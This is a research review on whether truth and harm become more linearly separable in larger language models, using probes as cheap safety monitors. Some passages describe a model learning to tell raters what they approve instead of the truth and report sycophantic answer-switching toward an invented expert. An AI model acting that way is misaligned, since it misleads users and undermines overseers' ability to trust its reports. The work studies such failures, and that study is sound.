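# How the Linear Separability of Truth and Harm Changes with Language Model Scale

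## Linear separability, model scale and weak labels

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers can often use very simple tools to extract facts about the input from them. The simplest is the linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers and compares it with a threshold. If a probe can sort true statements from false ones, or harmful requests from harmless ones, the two classes are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides them. Safety teams use such probes to monitor models with little computation. Probes may also indicate how easily training could make a concept influence a model's behaviour. Since 2023 several studies have reported that probes for truth, and more recently for harm, improve as models grow. It is a separate question whether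 this will make very capable models easier to train to be honest and harmless.

### Activations and probes

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The length of these vectors, the hidden dimension, usually grows with model size, meaning the number of parameters learned in training. Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters, has 28 layers and a hidden dimension of 3,584. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 280 vectors, and a researcher has to choose among them.

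Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, mostly read the model's activations at the full stop that ends a statement. They had found that replacing those activations could change whether the model then labeled the statement true or false. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, present each example as a user's message, read the activations at the last token of the prompt, and try several layers. They also fit a larger probe that reads all layers at every token. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

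For an activation vector x, the probe computes a score w · x + b, where w holds one weight per number in x and b sets the threshold. Two ways of finding w are common in this literature. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and adjusts w and b until the labelled examples get high probabilities for their correct labels, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. A difference-in-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, averages the activations of each class and uses the vector from one average to the other as w, without any optimisation.

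A toy model with a hidden dimension of two shows the whole procedure. Suppose two true statements have activations (3, 3) and (5, 3), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (3, 2). The averages are (4, 3) and (2, 2), so the difference-in-means direction is (2, 1). The score of a statement is twice its first number plus its second, and the midpoint between the averages puts the threshold at 8.5. All four statements fall on the correct side. That proves little, because a probe with thousands of weights can separate almost any few thousand examples, even ones with random labels. The test has to come from statements that played no part in the fitting:

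| New statement | Activation | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (4, 5) | 13 | true |
| True | (4, 2) | 10 | true |
| False | (4, 1) | 9 | true (wrong) |
| True | (2, 4) | 8 | false (wrong) |
| False | (2, 2) | 6 | false |
| False | (1, 3) | 5 | false |

Accuracy is four out of six, but it depends on the threshold, and a threshold that suits one dataset may work poorly on another. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Here the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, here 0.11. It makes progress near the ceiling easier to see, because a small rise in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error.

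Logistic regression with no penalty finds a different direction on the same four training points. It moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, which uses only the second number, so its direction is (0, 1) instead of (2, 1). It also gets four of the six new statements right, with an AUROC of 0.83. Two probes can thus perform about equally well but give different directions for the same concept, which is why Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference in means when they want the "truth direction" itself.

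The toy data also show the difference between salience and linear separability, which writers often confuse. Salience is the amount of variation a feature accounts for, and linear separability is how well a flat boundary divides the classes on new examples. A feature can have one without the other. The first number varies a great deal among the four training points but does not divide the classes, since a true and a false statement both have a 3. The second number barely varies but divides them perfectly.

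A probe's poor accuracy does not show that a model lacks the information. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used correct labels to fit probes to a strong model's final activations. The probes averaged 72% accuracy over a set of language tasks, while finetuning the model (training it further) on the same labels gave 82%.

### What "more linear" can mean

When a study reports that a concept is "more linear" in a larger model, it may mean any of three things.

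The most common evidence that separability improves with scale is higher probe accuracy on the same kind of data. The researcher splits one dataset, fits the probe on one part and tests it on the rest. Accuracy can then rise with model size because larger models have learned more facts and so have more to separate. Marks and Tegmark tried to avoid this problem by using statements that their models very likely understood. Wu and Wei's data leaves this explanation open because they sampled people and places at every level of fame, including obscure ones.

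Transfer is a probe's performance on a dataset or kind of statement it was not fitted on. A probe fitted on sentences such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" may have found truth, or only something that goes along with truth in such sentences, such as whether the wording is probable. Marks and Tegmark found that in Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, truth and the model's probability for the text correlated at 0.85 for plain statements about cities. With the word "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that tracks probable text would therefore do well on the plain statements and fail on the negated ones. Datasets differ in how much transfer they require. Wu and Wei keep whole relations, such as who is married to whom, out of the fitting data, so even their ordinary test requires some.

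A concept can also be considered more linear if a probe needs fewer labels to find it. Probes on two models may reach the same error with a million labels, while only one gets close to that error with a thousand. To measure this, Wu and Wei fit each probe at ten label counts between 32 and one million, then estimate how many labels bring its error halfway from chance to the best it can reach.

### What counts as truth and as harm

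In most of these studies, truth means the factuality of a plain statement. For example, a probe should classify "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" as false. Marks and Tegmark exclude several related notions, such as insincere opinions and compliance. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the model has complied, but the statement is false. Because they use only uncontroversial statements, they also cannot distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

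Burns and colleagues define honesty as a model reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct, so honesty differs from truth. An honest model can state a falsehood by mistake, and it can accurately describe someone else's lie. The two notions are still easy to confuse. In a list of capabilities worth eliciting, the same paper describes honesty as whether a given statement is true or false.

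Harm has no single definition across the studies, and the differences affect what a probe has to detect.

- Harm of a request concerns what the user asks for. Wu and Wei pair "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home" with the same sentence about "stage money" notes.
- Harm of a response concerns what the model writes back. If a user asks how to get into a former partner's social media account, a refusal is a harmless response, and a recommendation of a tracking app is a harmful one. The request is the same in both cases.
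- Breach of a written policy depends on the rule as well as the text. Wu and Wei show that tracking-app exchange once with a clause on cybercrime, which it violates, and once with a clause on physical harm, which it does not. About 89% of the examples in this dataset ask about a model's response, and the rest about a user's message alone.

The printer example is a minimal pair, two texts that are identical except for the words that decide the label. This design guards against probes that only detect vocabulary. Wu and Wei trained a classifier on 14 public safety datasets using only which words and word pairs occur in the text, and it reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on every one. When vocabulary alone predicts the labels that well, a good probe score is weak evidence that the probe detects harm as a concept.

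Wu and Wei get truth labels by looking up facts in a table, but their policy labels come from human votes, categories listed in the source datasets and, in part, other language models.

### Weak labels

Developers shape a model's behaviour largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A rater could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

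Weak labels are labels that are few or partly wrong because the supervisor is less able than the model in training. They may be few because careful checking takes scarce experts a long time. Their errors may be random, as when a rater slips, or systematic, as when a rater accepts every answer that sounds confident. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the model can learn them. A model capable enough to predict its raters might learn to give the answer they would approve instead of the correct one.

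No superhuman models with known correct answers exist to test this on, so Burns and colleagues used an analogous setup in which a small model labeled examples and a much larger one was trained on those labels. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the larger model outperforms the small one. This happened in nearly all their comparisons, though the larger model usually fell well short of what it could do with correct labels.

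*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests that training a strong model on a weaker model's labels could work because the supervisor does not have to teach the concept. A strong model should already represent it after pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text, so the labels only have to elicit it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the paper's co-authors, connected this idea to the model's internals in 2024 in "IIIc. Superalignment", a chapter of his online essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a superhuman model that breaks the law should already know that it is doing so, and that the concept of breaking the law will be salient in its representations. For him, the remaining question is whether people can "summon" the concept with only weak supervision.

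### The argument in four premises

The probe results seem to support this hope. If truth and harm are more linearly separable in larger models, then a few labels, or flawed ones, should bring out honesty and harmlessness more easily in far more capable models than in present ones. That conclusion rests on four premises.

1. Truth and harm become easier to separate linearly as models grow. Marks and Tegmark first reported such a trend for truth in 2023, from three sizes of LLaMA-2. They suggest that small models represent surface features of a text, while large ones represent more abstract notions that apply across topics. Wu and Wei find probe error falling with size for harm as well.

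2. The trend continues to far more capable models. The studies measure size in parameters, whereas the premise concerns ability, including ability beyond that of any human. It also concerns the content of the concept. Burns and colleagues list as an assumption of their own plan that a concept such as honesty will be natural to future models, and that the models will extend it to new cases in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does.

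3. Easier separation lets weak labels find the intended concept. The difference-in-means probe shows why one might expect this. Suppose the classes are balanced and a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random. Each class average then contains a share e of the other class, and the vector between the averages becomes (1 − 2e) times what it was. With 20% of the labels wrong it shrinks to 60% of its length and still points the same way, so the wider the original gap between the classes, the fewer examples it takes to find the direction despite the noise. For errors that follow a pattern, the premise has to claim more: that the intended concept is easier for the model to pick up than the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes.

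4. A concept that can be read out can be trained into behaviour. In the best case Burns and colleagues describe, developers turn the concept into a reward model, a program that scores outputs, and train the system to score highly. This assumes either that a small amount of such training is enough or that the scorer stays accurate while the system learns to satisfy it. They also describe a more modest use, in which people question the model by hand and use its answers to work out a sturdier method. Their plan starts from a pretrained model that they assume has no long-term goals of its own, and therefore no reason to deceive the people who are training it.

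## Comparisons of a few model sizes on simple true and false statements

The first premise, that truth becomes easier to separate as models grow, comes from a comparison of three models in *The Geometry of Truth*. The first version of the paper dealt mainly with LLaMA-13B, from Meta's first LLaMA series, and Marks and Tegmark listed the single scale among its limitations. In a later revision, they compared the 7B, 13B and 70B models from Meta's next series, LLaMA-2.

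### The statements

Marks and Tegmark built datasets of simple statements. One dataset has 1,496 statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". They used only cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants. They chose countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appears in the true ones, so that an ending such as "China" doesn't reveal whether a statement is true. Another dataset has 354 Spanish words with right or wrong translations, which Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked by hand. Two more contain 1,980 number comparisons each, one phrased with "larger than" and the other with "smaller than".

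They made harder variants of these. One variant adds "not" to every city and translation statement, which reverses its label but keeps the subject matter. Another joins two city statements with "and", making a statement that is true only if both halves are. Each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so the whole is true half the time. They also tested their probes on other researchers' data, including about 32,000 factual claims that range from the familiar to the obscure, such as one about the official religion of the Malacca sultanate.

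### What the projections show at each size

Before fitting any probes, Marks and Tegmark examined the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. They plotted each statement by its position along these two directions, reducing thousands of dimensions to two. The method ignores the labels, which are used only to colour the points afterwards. If true and false statements still fall on different sides of the plot, truth is salient in that dataset as well as linearly separable.

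This happened for all the simple datasets in LLaMA-13B, and after Marks and Tegmark removed the first few components, almost no linear information about truth remained. The result depends on how uniform the statements are. In a dataset of claims about companies, the three clusters in the plot correspond to three sentence templates.

The number comparisons change most with model size. At 7B, the statements cluster by surface features, such as which number words they contain. At 13B, true and false statements separate cleanly within each of the two datasets, but the direction from false to true for "larger than" runs from true to false for "smaller than". At 70B, they separate along the same direction in both datasets.

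The 13B results are what one would expect if the model represents whether the first number is larger. That feature marks the true statements in one dataset and the false ones in the other, so a probe fitted on either dataset would classify held-out statements of the same kind very accurately but mislabel almost all of the other dataset.

### Two features that agree on one dataset and disagree on another

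Marks and Tegmark suggest that such reversals occur because a model represents truth along one direction and, along another, a feature that correlates with truth only in some datasets. For statements about cities, that feature might be close association, as between Beijing and China. Among plain statements, the true ones score higher on both features. Among negated statements, the false ones score higher on association, because "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false but still names a closely associated pair.

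A little geometry shows what follows. Let p be the gap between true and false statements along the truth direction and q the gap along the association direction, and assume that the two directions are perpendicular. The difference in means is then (p, q) for plain statements and (p, −q) for negated ones. The cosine of the angle between them is

(p² − q²) / (p² + q²).

If association dominates, the cosine is close to −1 and the two datasets separate in opposite directions, as the comparisons do at 13B. If the gaps are equal, the cosine is 0 and the directions are perpendicular, as they roughly are for plain and negated city statements in LLaMA-13B. If truth dominates, the cosine approaches 1 and the directions line up, as they do for comparisons at 70B. A probe fitted and tested on one dataset can be accurate in all three cases, so its held-out accuracy does not distinguish them. Fitting on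 both datasets together helps because the q terms cancel, leaving (p, 0).

On this account, larger models have a larger p relative to q. Marks and Tegmark think mid-sized models may represent notions such as close association or accurate recall of facts, which are enough for some datasets but misleading for others.

Marks and Tegmark considered two rival explanations. The first is that a model has no truth feature, only separate features for things like number size and the link between a city and its country. They think their transfer and intervention results are evidence against this, because it would require some feature other than truth to track truth in every dataset and also control the model's answers. The second is that a model represents the truth of comparisons, negations and translations as several unrelated features. They found that fitting on statements together with their opposites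 improves transfer, which supports their own account, but they considered the question open.

### The difference-in-means probe and transfer

Transfer puts this account to the test. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on one dataset and tested them on the others, using logistic regression, a method without labels called contrast-consistent search, and the difference-in-means probe. The last has the formula

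θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,  P(true) = σ(θ · x),

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of true and false statements and σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. They subtract the dataset's mean from the activations first, so the formula needs no threshold.

For new statements of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected version of the probe, σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x). Σ is the matrix describing how activations vary within each class, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions that vary for reasons other than truth. In the earlier toy example, all the variation within a class was in the first number, so the correction would move nearly all the weight to the second, the direction logistic regression found. Marks and Tegmark prove that the corrected probe and logistic regression agree on average when the classes have the same bell-shaped spread. The uncorrected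 probe transfers better to other kinds of statements.

In LLaMA-13B, probes fitted only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 90% accuracy, with every fitting method. For probes fitted on plain and negated city statements, the first version of the paper gives average accuracies of 73% for logistic regression, 84% for contrast-consistent search and 86% for the difference in means. The revision reports results for every pairing of training and test datasets at each size of LLaMA-2, and transfer between datasets improves from 7B to 13B to 70B.

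Better transfer could still mean that larger models are better at recognising probable text. As a control, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages and ended each with either its most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. A probe trained to tell these endings apart did better than chance on some true-false datasets but poorly on most. It did worst where truth is unrelated to probability, as in the comparisons, or opposed to it, as in the negated translations, where the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the text is −0.89. The truth probes therefore detect something that a probability probe misses.

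### Changing the model's answers

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the activations. They gave the model a list of Spanish translations, each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE, and then one more translation without a label. They added the truth direction to the activations at the last word and full stop of that final translation to make the rest of the model process a false statement as true, or subtracted it to do the reverse.

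Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The revised paper scores the first kind of intervention as

(D after the intervention − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

A score of 0 means that the intervention changed nothing, and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does real true ones. For the second kind, the roles of true and false are swapped. The scores below are for a direction that logistic regression found from the "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets together:

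| Intervention | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Make false translations look true | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Make true translations look false | 0.13 | 1.02 |

At 13B, a direction learned from number comparisons hardly affects how the model judges Spanish vocabulary. At 70B, it controls the judgement fully one way and about halfway the other.

The 13B scores do not show that the smaller model lacks a usable truth direction. In the first version of the paper, LLaMA-13B leaned towards TRUE by 0.55 on true translations. Subtracting the direction that logistic regression found from city statements roughly cancelled this lean. Subtracting the direction that difference-in-means found from the same statements turned it into a lean of 0.77 towards FALSE. The model and labels were the same, so logistic regression missed an existing direction that strongly affects the answers. Part of the improvement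 with scale may be that ordinary methods find the direction more easily, which is close to what the third premise requires. However, these experiments used plentiful and correct labels.

The difference-in-means direction for merely probable text also moved false translations towards TRUE, from −0.45 to 0.23, the same value that the logistic regression direction from city statements reached. Marks and Tegmark call the effect of the probability directions small and inconsistent, since the one from logistic regression pushed the wrong way, but the difference-in-means effect was not small. They also found that the 7B and 13B models gather information about a whole statement at its full stop, while the 70B model does so for city statements but not for Spanish translations. Probes transfer poorly to and from statements joined with "or", and Marks has no explanation. Many training sets did not determine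 the best threshold, so the findings concern directions more than complete classifiers.

### Negation across two generations of Llama

Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier shown that truth probes fitted on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and they blamed the probing methods. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the models were responsible. They tested eight Llama models and Mistral-7B on six topics: animal classes, city locations, chemical symbols, inventors' home countries, Spanish words and assorted scientific facts. For each topic, they fitted four kinds of probe, including a small neural network, on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, which require the same knowledge. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on negated statements was above 0.5.

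| Model | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4, with scientific facts borderline |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The chat and instruct versions are post-trained. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well, which supports the view that the choice of model matters more than the choice of probe. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models.

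The criterion is very lenient, since it counts an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing, the same as 1.0. If every probe guessed at random, each topic would have an even chance of success, and four or more of the six would succeed about a third of the time. The zero for Llama-2-7B is more informative, because guessing would produce it only once in 64 tries. It suggests that the probes on that model are systematically backwards. In the terms used above, a difference-in-means probe fitted on plain statements separates negated ones by p² − q², which changes sign where p equals q. The count therefore shows for how many topics truth outweighs the competing feature, but not by how much.

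The models in this table differ in generation as well as size. Llama-3.1-8B matches Llama-2-13B with fewer parameters, and Mistral-7B succeeds on four topics where Llama-2-7B, with about as many parameters, succeeds on none. Among models with 7B to 8B parameters, the choice of model therefore changes the number of topics as much as going from 7B to 13B does within Llama-2. Only two comparisons hold the generation fixed, 7B against 13B in Llama-2 and 8B against 70B in Llama-3.1. Bao and colleagues rank their models by general benchmark scores, and their claim is about capability. That is closer to the second premise, but newer generations differ in training data and methods as well as capability.

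The test also uses only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the variation within each class. For Llama-2-7B, this measure had a clear peak only for Spanish words, so part of the model's failure may be due to a poor choice of layer. Bao and colleagues found that probes on a randomly initialised Llama-3.1-8B scored close to chance, which rules out the possibility that the probes create the truth direction themselves.

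### Newer model families

Researchers have since looked at truth directions in the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Google's Gemma models and newer Llamas, mostly below 15B. The closest to a size comparison comes from Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*. They asked post-trained models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements, then removed a direction from the activations and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. They also looked for sets of two to five perpendicular directions, any mixture of which would have the same effect. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched:

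| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |

With one direction, every model scores at or near the maximum, so size makes no visible difference. Size matters only when the method needs several directions, and even then the 14B model does slightly worse than the 7B model. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which may simply make extra directions easier to find.

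Yu and colleagues inspected two-dimensional projections and report that true and false statements separate less clearly in their smaller models, especially in later layers. They suggest that the abstraction may emerge with scale. They describe their models as ranging from 1.5B to 7B, but their results cover 2B to 14B.

Other work finds truth directions that transfer well in models smaller than Llama-2-7B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed every layer of instruct versions of Llama at 3B and 8B and Gemma-2 at 2B and 9B. Transfer between simple factual statements was strong in all four. The test differed from the one Llama-2-7B failed, because it used only city statements for these tasks. Still, strong transfer in a 2B model from a newer family makes it unlikely that a model needs 7B or 13B parameters for its truth directions to transfer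 well.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) shows what may be happening inside a small model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted on affirmative statements has an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually scores false negated statements higher than true ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is −0.415. If the two directions have the same length, then by the formula above, the competing gap q is about 1.6 times the truth gap p. Combining the two directions into one raised the AUROC on negated statements to 0.954.

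Even a 1.5B model can represent truth so that a single direction separates true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated, provided the labelled examples include both kinds. If the probe were fitted only on affirmative statements, this model would fail the test, as Llama-2-7B does. In the negation test, then, probes fitted on narrow examples do better as models get larger. This is a weaker claim than that truth directions emerge only in large models, but the improvement is useful for weak supervision, because supervisors may only be able to label some kinds of case.

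*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) had already reported a structure of this kind in LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B, with one direction for truth in general and another that reverses under negation. Bao and colleagues disagree in part, because they think the affirmative and general truth directions grow closer together as models become more capable. The disagreement is hard to resolve from these models, none of which is larger than 13B.

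Differences between model families can be as large as any effect of size. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models using a probe for correctness, fitted on one of three datasets and tested on the other two. It measures how far the probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common label. On new datasets, the Llama probe kept 81% of this advantage. The Gemma probe fell below guessing by 54% of its original advantage, and the Qwen probe fell slightly below guessing. Comparing a small Gemma, a mid-sized Qwen and a larger Llama could therefore show a convincing trend with size that came entirely from differences between families.

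Mixing base and post-trained models seems to matter less. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), the accuracies of truth probes on the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B differ by at most about three percentage points across four topics (for inventors, 91.1% and 87.9%). A third version, with a different kind of post-training, performed at chance on these datasets and was left out of the comparison, so post-training is not always harmless. In Bao and colleagues' results, the base and post-trained versions succeed on the same number of topics except at 70B, where they differ by one.

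### What three or four sizes can show

The LLaMA-2 comparison is the cleanest of these because its three models come from one developer and one generation. The shift from opposite directions at 13B to a common direction at 70B is qualitative, and the transfer and intervention results follow the same trend. But these measurements aren't independent, because they come from the same three trained models. If size had no effect, three models would still come out in order of size by chance one time in six, and four models one time in 24. Nobody has trained several copies of each size to measure how much models of the same size differ.

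Vicidomini found that after the layer where truth is easiest to read, attention and the feed-forward block push the activations in opposite directions along the truth axis. Measurements on four models suggested that this conflict depended on scale, but across ten models it did not follow parameter count. The same work illustrates why parameter count is a poor measure of what a model knows. On a test of factual completions, Llama-3.2-1B answered 36% correctly and the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B 32%, although the comparison is rough because the two families phrase their completions differently.

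Three model sizes are also too few to show the shape of a trend. LLaMA-2-70B has more than five times the parameters of the 13B model, and Marks and Tegmark tested nothing in between, so the common direction for comparisons could have appeared gradually or suddenly. A smooth curve that levels off just past 70B can fit the three points as well as one that keeps rising for many more doublings. This difference is crucial for the second premise. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis about highly capable models remains untested beyond 70B.

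## Transfer tests across different kinds of truth

The statements in the studies above mostly concern single facts, such as which country a city is in. To supervise a model for honesty, probes would also have to work on conclusions the model must reason out and answers a user does not want to hear. Probes fitted on simple facts often fail on these. Across the few model sizes researchers have compared, the failures shrink a little or not at all as models get larger.

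### From one fact to several steps

Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks that need progressively more steps, six about cities and three about arithmetic. Half of the statements in each task are true.

| Task | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two joined facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
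| A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
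| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe on each task and tested it on the others, reporting the most detail for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 25 of 32, a probe fitted on single facts also did well on negated facts, joined facts and counts over two cities. They suspect that the model judges a two-city count by checking two facts, without counting. Transfer breaks down with five cities. A probe fitted on two-city counts has an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city counts, while one fitted on five-city counts reaches 0.82 on new examples. The activations therefore contain information about whether a five-city count is right, but mostly along a direction that the two-city probe does not capture.

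The drop comes as soon as the list has three cities, and adding a fourth and a fifth makes little further difference. This suggests that counting is more of an obstacle than sentence length, although harder statements are also longer in these tasks and Poulis and colleagues do not rule out an effect of length. Similarly, in arithmetic, a probe fitted on one-operation equations works well on new one-operation equations, worse on two operations and worse still on three. Even when the probe is fitted on two-operation equations, its AUROC on three operations stays below 0.65.

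A probe can only find an answer that the model has computed by the end of the statement. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether their models could judge the statements correctly when asked, so some of the failures may come from weak arithmetic. If so, larger models would give better probes just because they calculate better.

Truth also becomes less salient as statements involve more steps. At layer 25, the truth direction accounts for 17% of the variation in activations for single facts, about 1% for five-city counts and 0.5% for three-operation equations. If labels bring out a concept more easily when it is salient, a supervisor would have the most trouble with harder statements, where supervision is also most useful.

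### Depth inside the model

In Poulis and colleagues' layer-by-layer results for Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities classify new affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they score close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, they classify both kinds well. The reversal on negated statements that separates small models from large ones in the tests above therefore also separates early layers from later ones within this model.

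To explain this, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along each of the two directions from *Truth is Universal*, the general one and the one that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounts for more. *Truth is Universal* used only layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues think it captured a transitional stage in the model's processing. In the earlier formula, the competing gap q is larger than the truth gap p in early layers and smaller in later ones.

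This makes it risky to compare model sizes at one layer each. The following invented numbers show how the comparison can go wrong. They give the AUROC on negated statements of a probe fitted on affirmative ones:

| Depth, as a share of all layers | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Both models represent truth consistently, but the larger one does so earlier relative to its depth. Comparing them only at 40% of their depth, where the larger model's AUROC is double the smaller's, could wrongly suggest that only the larger model does. Comparing them at the same layer number could wrongly suggest that only the smaller one does, because layer 12 is more than a third of the way through a 32-layer model but only 15% of the way through an 80-layer one.

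A probe's accuracy on its own kind of statement does not show which layer will transfer best, because that accuracy is already nearly perfect at layer 4, where transfer fails completely. Bao and colleagues instead used a measure of separation, which led them to choose layer 12 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 33 for the 70B model. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong at layer 12 in the 8B instruct version, so a small change of layer could decide whether a topic passes the negation test. Some of the 8B model's failures on that test may therefore come from the choice of layer rather than the model's size.

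The choice of layer also matters for harder questions. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, gave models multiple-choice questions with each candidate answer filled in. From 50 labelled questions, they computed the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, then picked the candidate that scored highest along that direction. On school science questions, accuracy was 44.7% for Llama-3.2-1B, 61.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 66.5% for Gemma-2-2B. The apparent trend with size depends partly on the layer used. Llama-3.2-1B reaches 53.2% at a different layer from the one Armstrong and colleagues selected on held-out questions, which removes about half of its gap to Qwen2.5-1.5B.

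They report that the best layer lies between 56% and 70% of the way through each of their five models, which range from 1B to 8B parameters. This consistency would make it easier to compare model sizes. However, they searched only from about 60% of the depth upwards, and the layer selected for the 1B model was the earliest they tried, so its true optimum could be earlier.

### Asking the model to judge

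The prompt can also change the truth direction. In the results above, Poulis and colleagues showed the model only a statement. They also tested a version with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the probe directions from the two versions are nearly perpendicular in the early and middle layers. Directions from differently worded requests for a judgement, however, are closely aligned with one another.

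Asking the model for a judgement improved some transfers. Probes fitted on two-operation arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Poulis and colleagues tested whether other added text would have the same effect, using a nonsense sentence and "Read the following sentence." Both shifted the directions somewhat but did not produce the same gain. Keeping the question but dropping the word "Answer" left the directions close to those from the bare statement. The effect may therefore depend on the model computing its judgement at the last token, where the probe is applied.

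In the two Gemma models, the gain showed up mainly in probes fitted on counting tasks and tested on simple facts. Transfer from simple facts to the harder counting tasks remained low in all four models with every prompt.

### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

Statements can also differ in what makes them true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested five kinds of truth:

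- definitions, such as a triangle having three sides
- facts about the world
- logical inferences
- facts within fiction, such as Peter Pan being able to fly
- ethical judgements of everyday actions.

The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probed at layer 33. A probe fitted on any one of the five kinds of truth scored above 0.95 on new examples of that kind and transferred well to the others. For example, a probe fitted on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts.

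The probes failed on two datasets of lies. One concerns sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a message from an invented expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted an answer as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's, which happened on 8.5% of questions. Each lie has a matching honest example with the same question and expert biography, in which the expert favours the model's original answer. Probes fitted on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on this dataset, barely better than guessing.

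In the other dataset, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person making statements about the world, so a true statement counts as the lie because it goes against the request. A probe that tracked only the facts would score close to 0, and one that tracked only compliance would score close to 1. The AUROC was again about 0.55, so the probes do neither consistently. The label is also debatable, since it's odd to call a true statement a lie just because the user asked for a false one. The sycophancy result is clearer evidence of a gap between truth and honesty.

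Ying and colleagues then fitted one probe on all the datasets. It worked about as well on each dataset as the best probe fitted on a single dataset. They conclude that a general truth direction exists even where probes fitted on one domain fail to find it. Similarly, fitting a probe on affirmative and negated statements together finds a direction that works for both.

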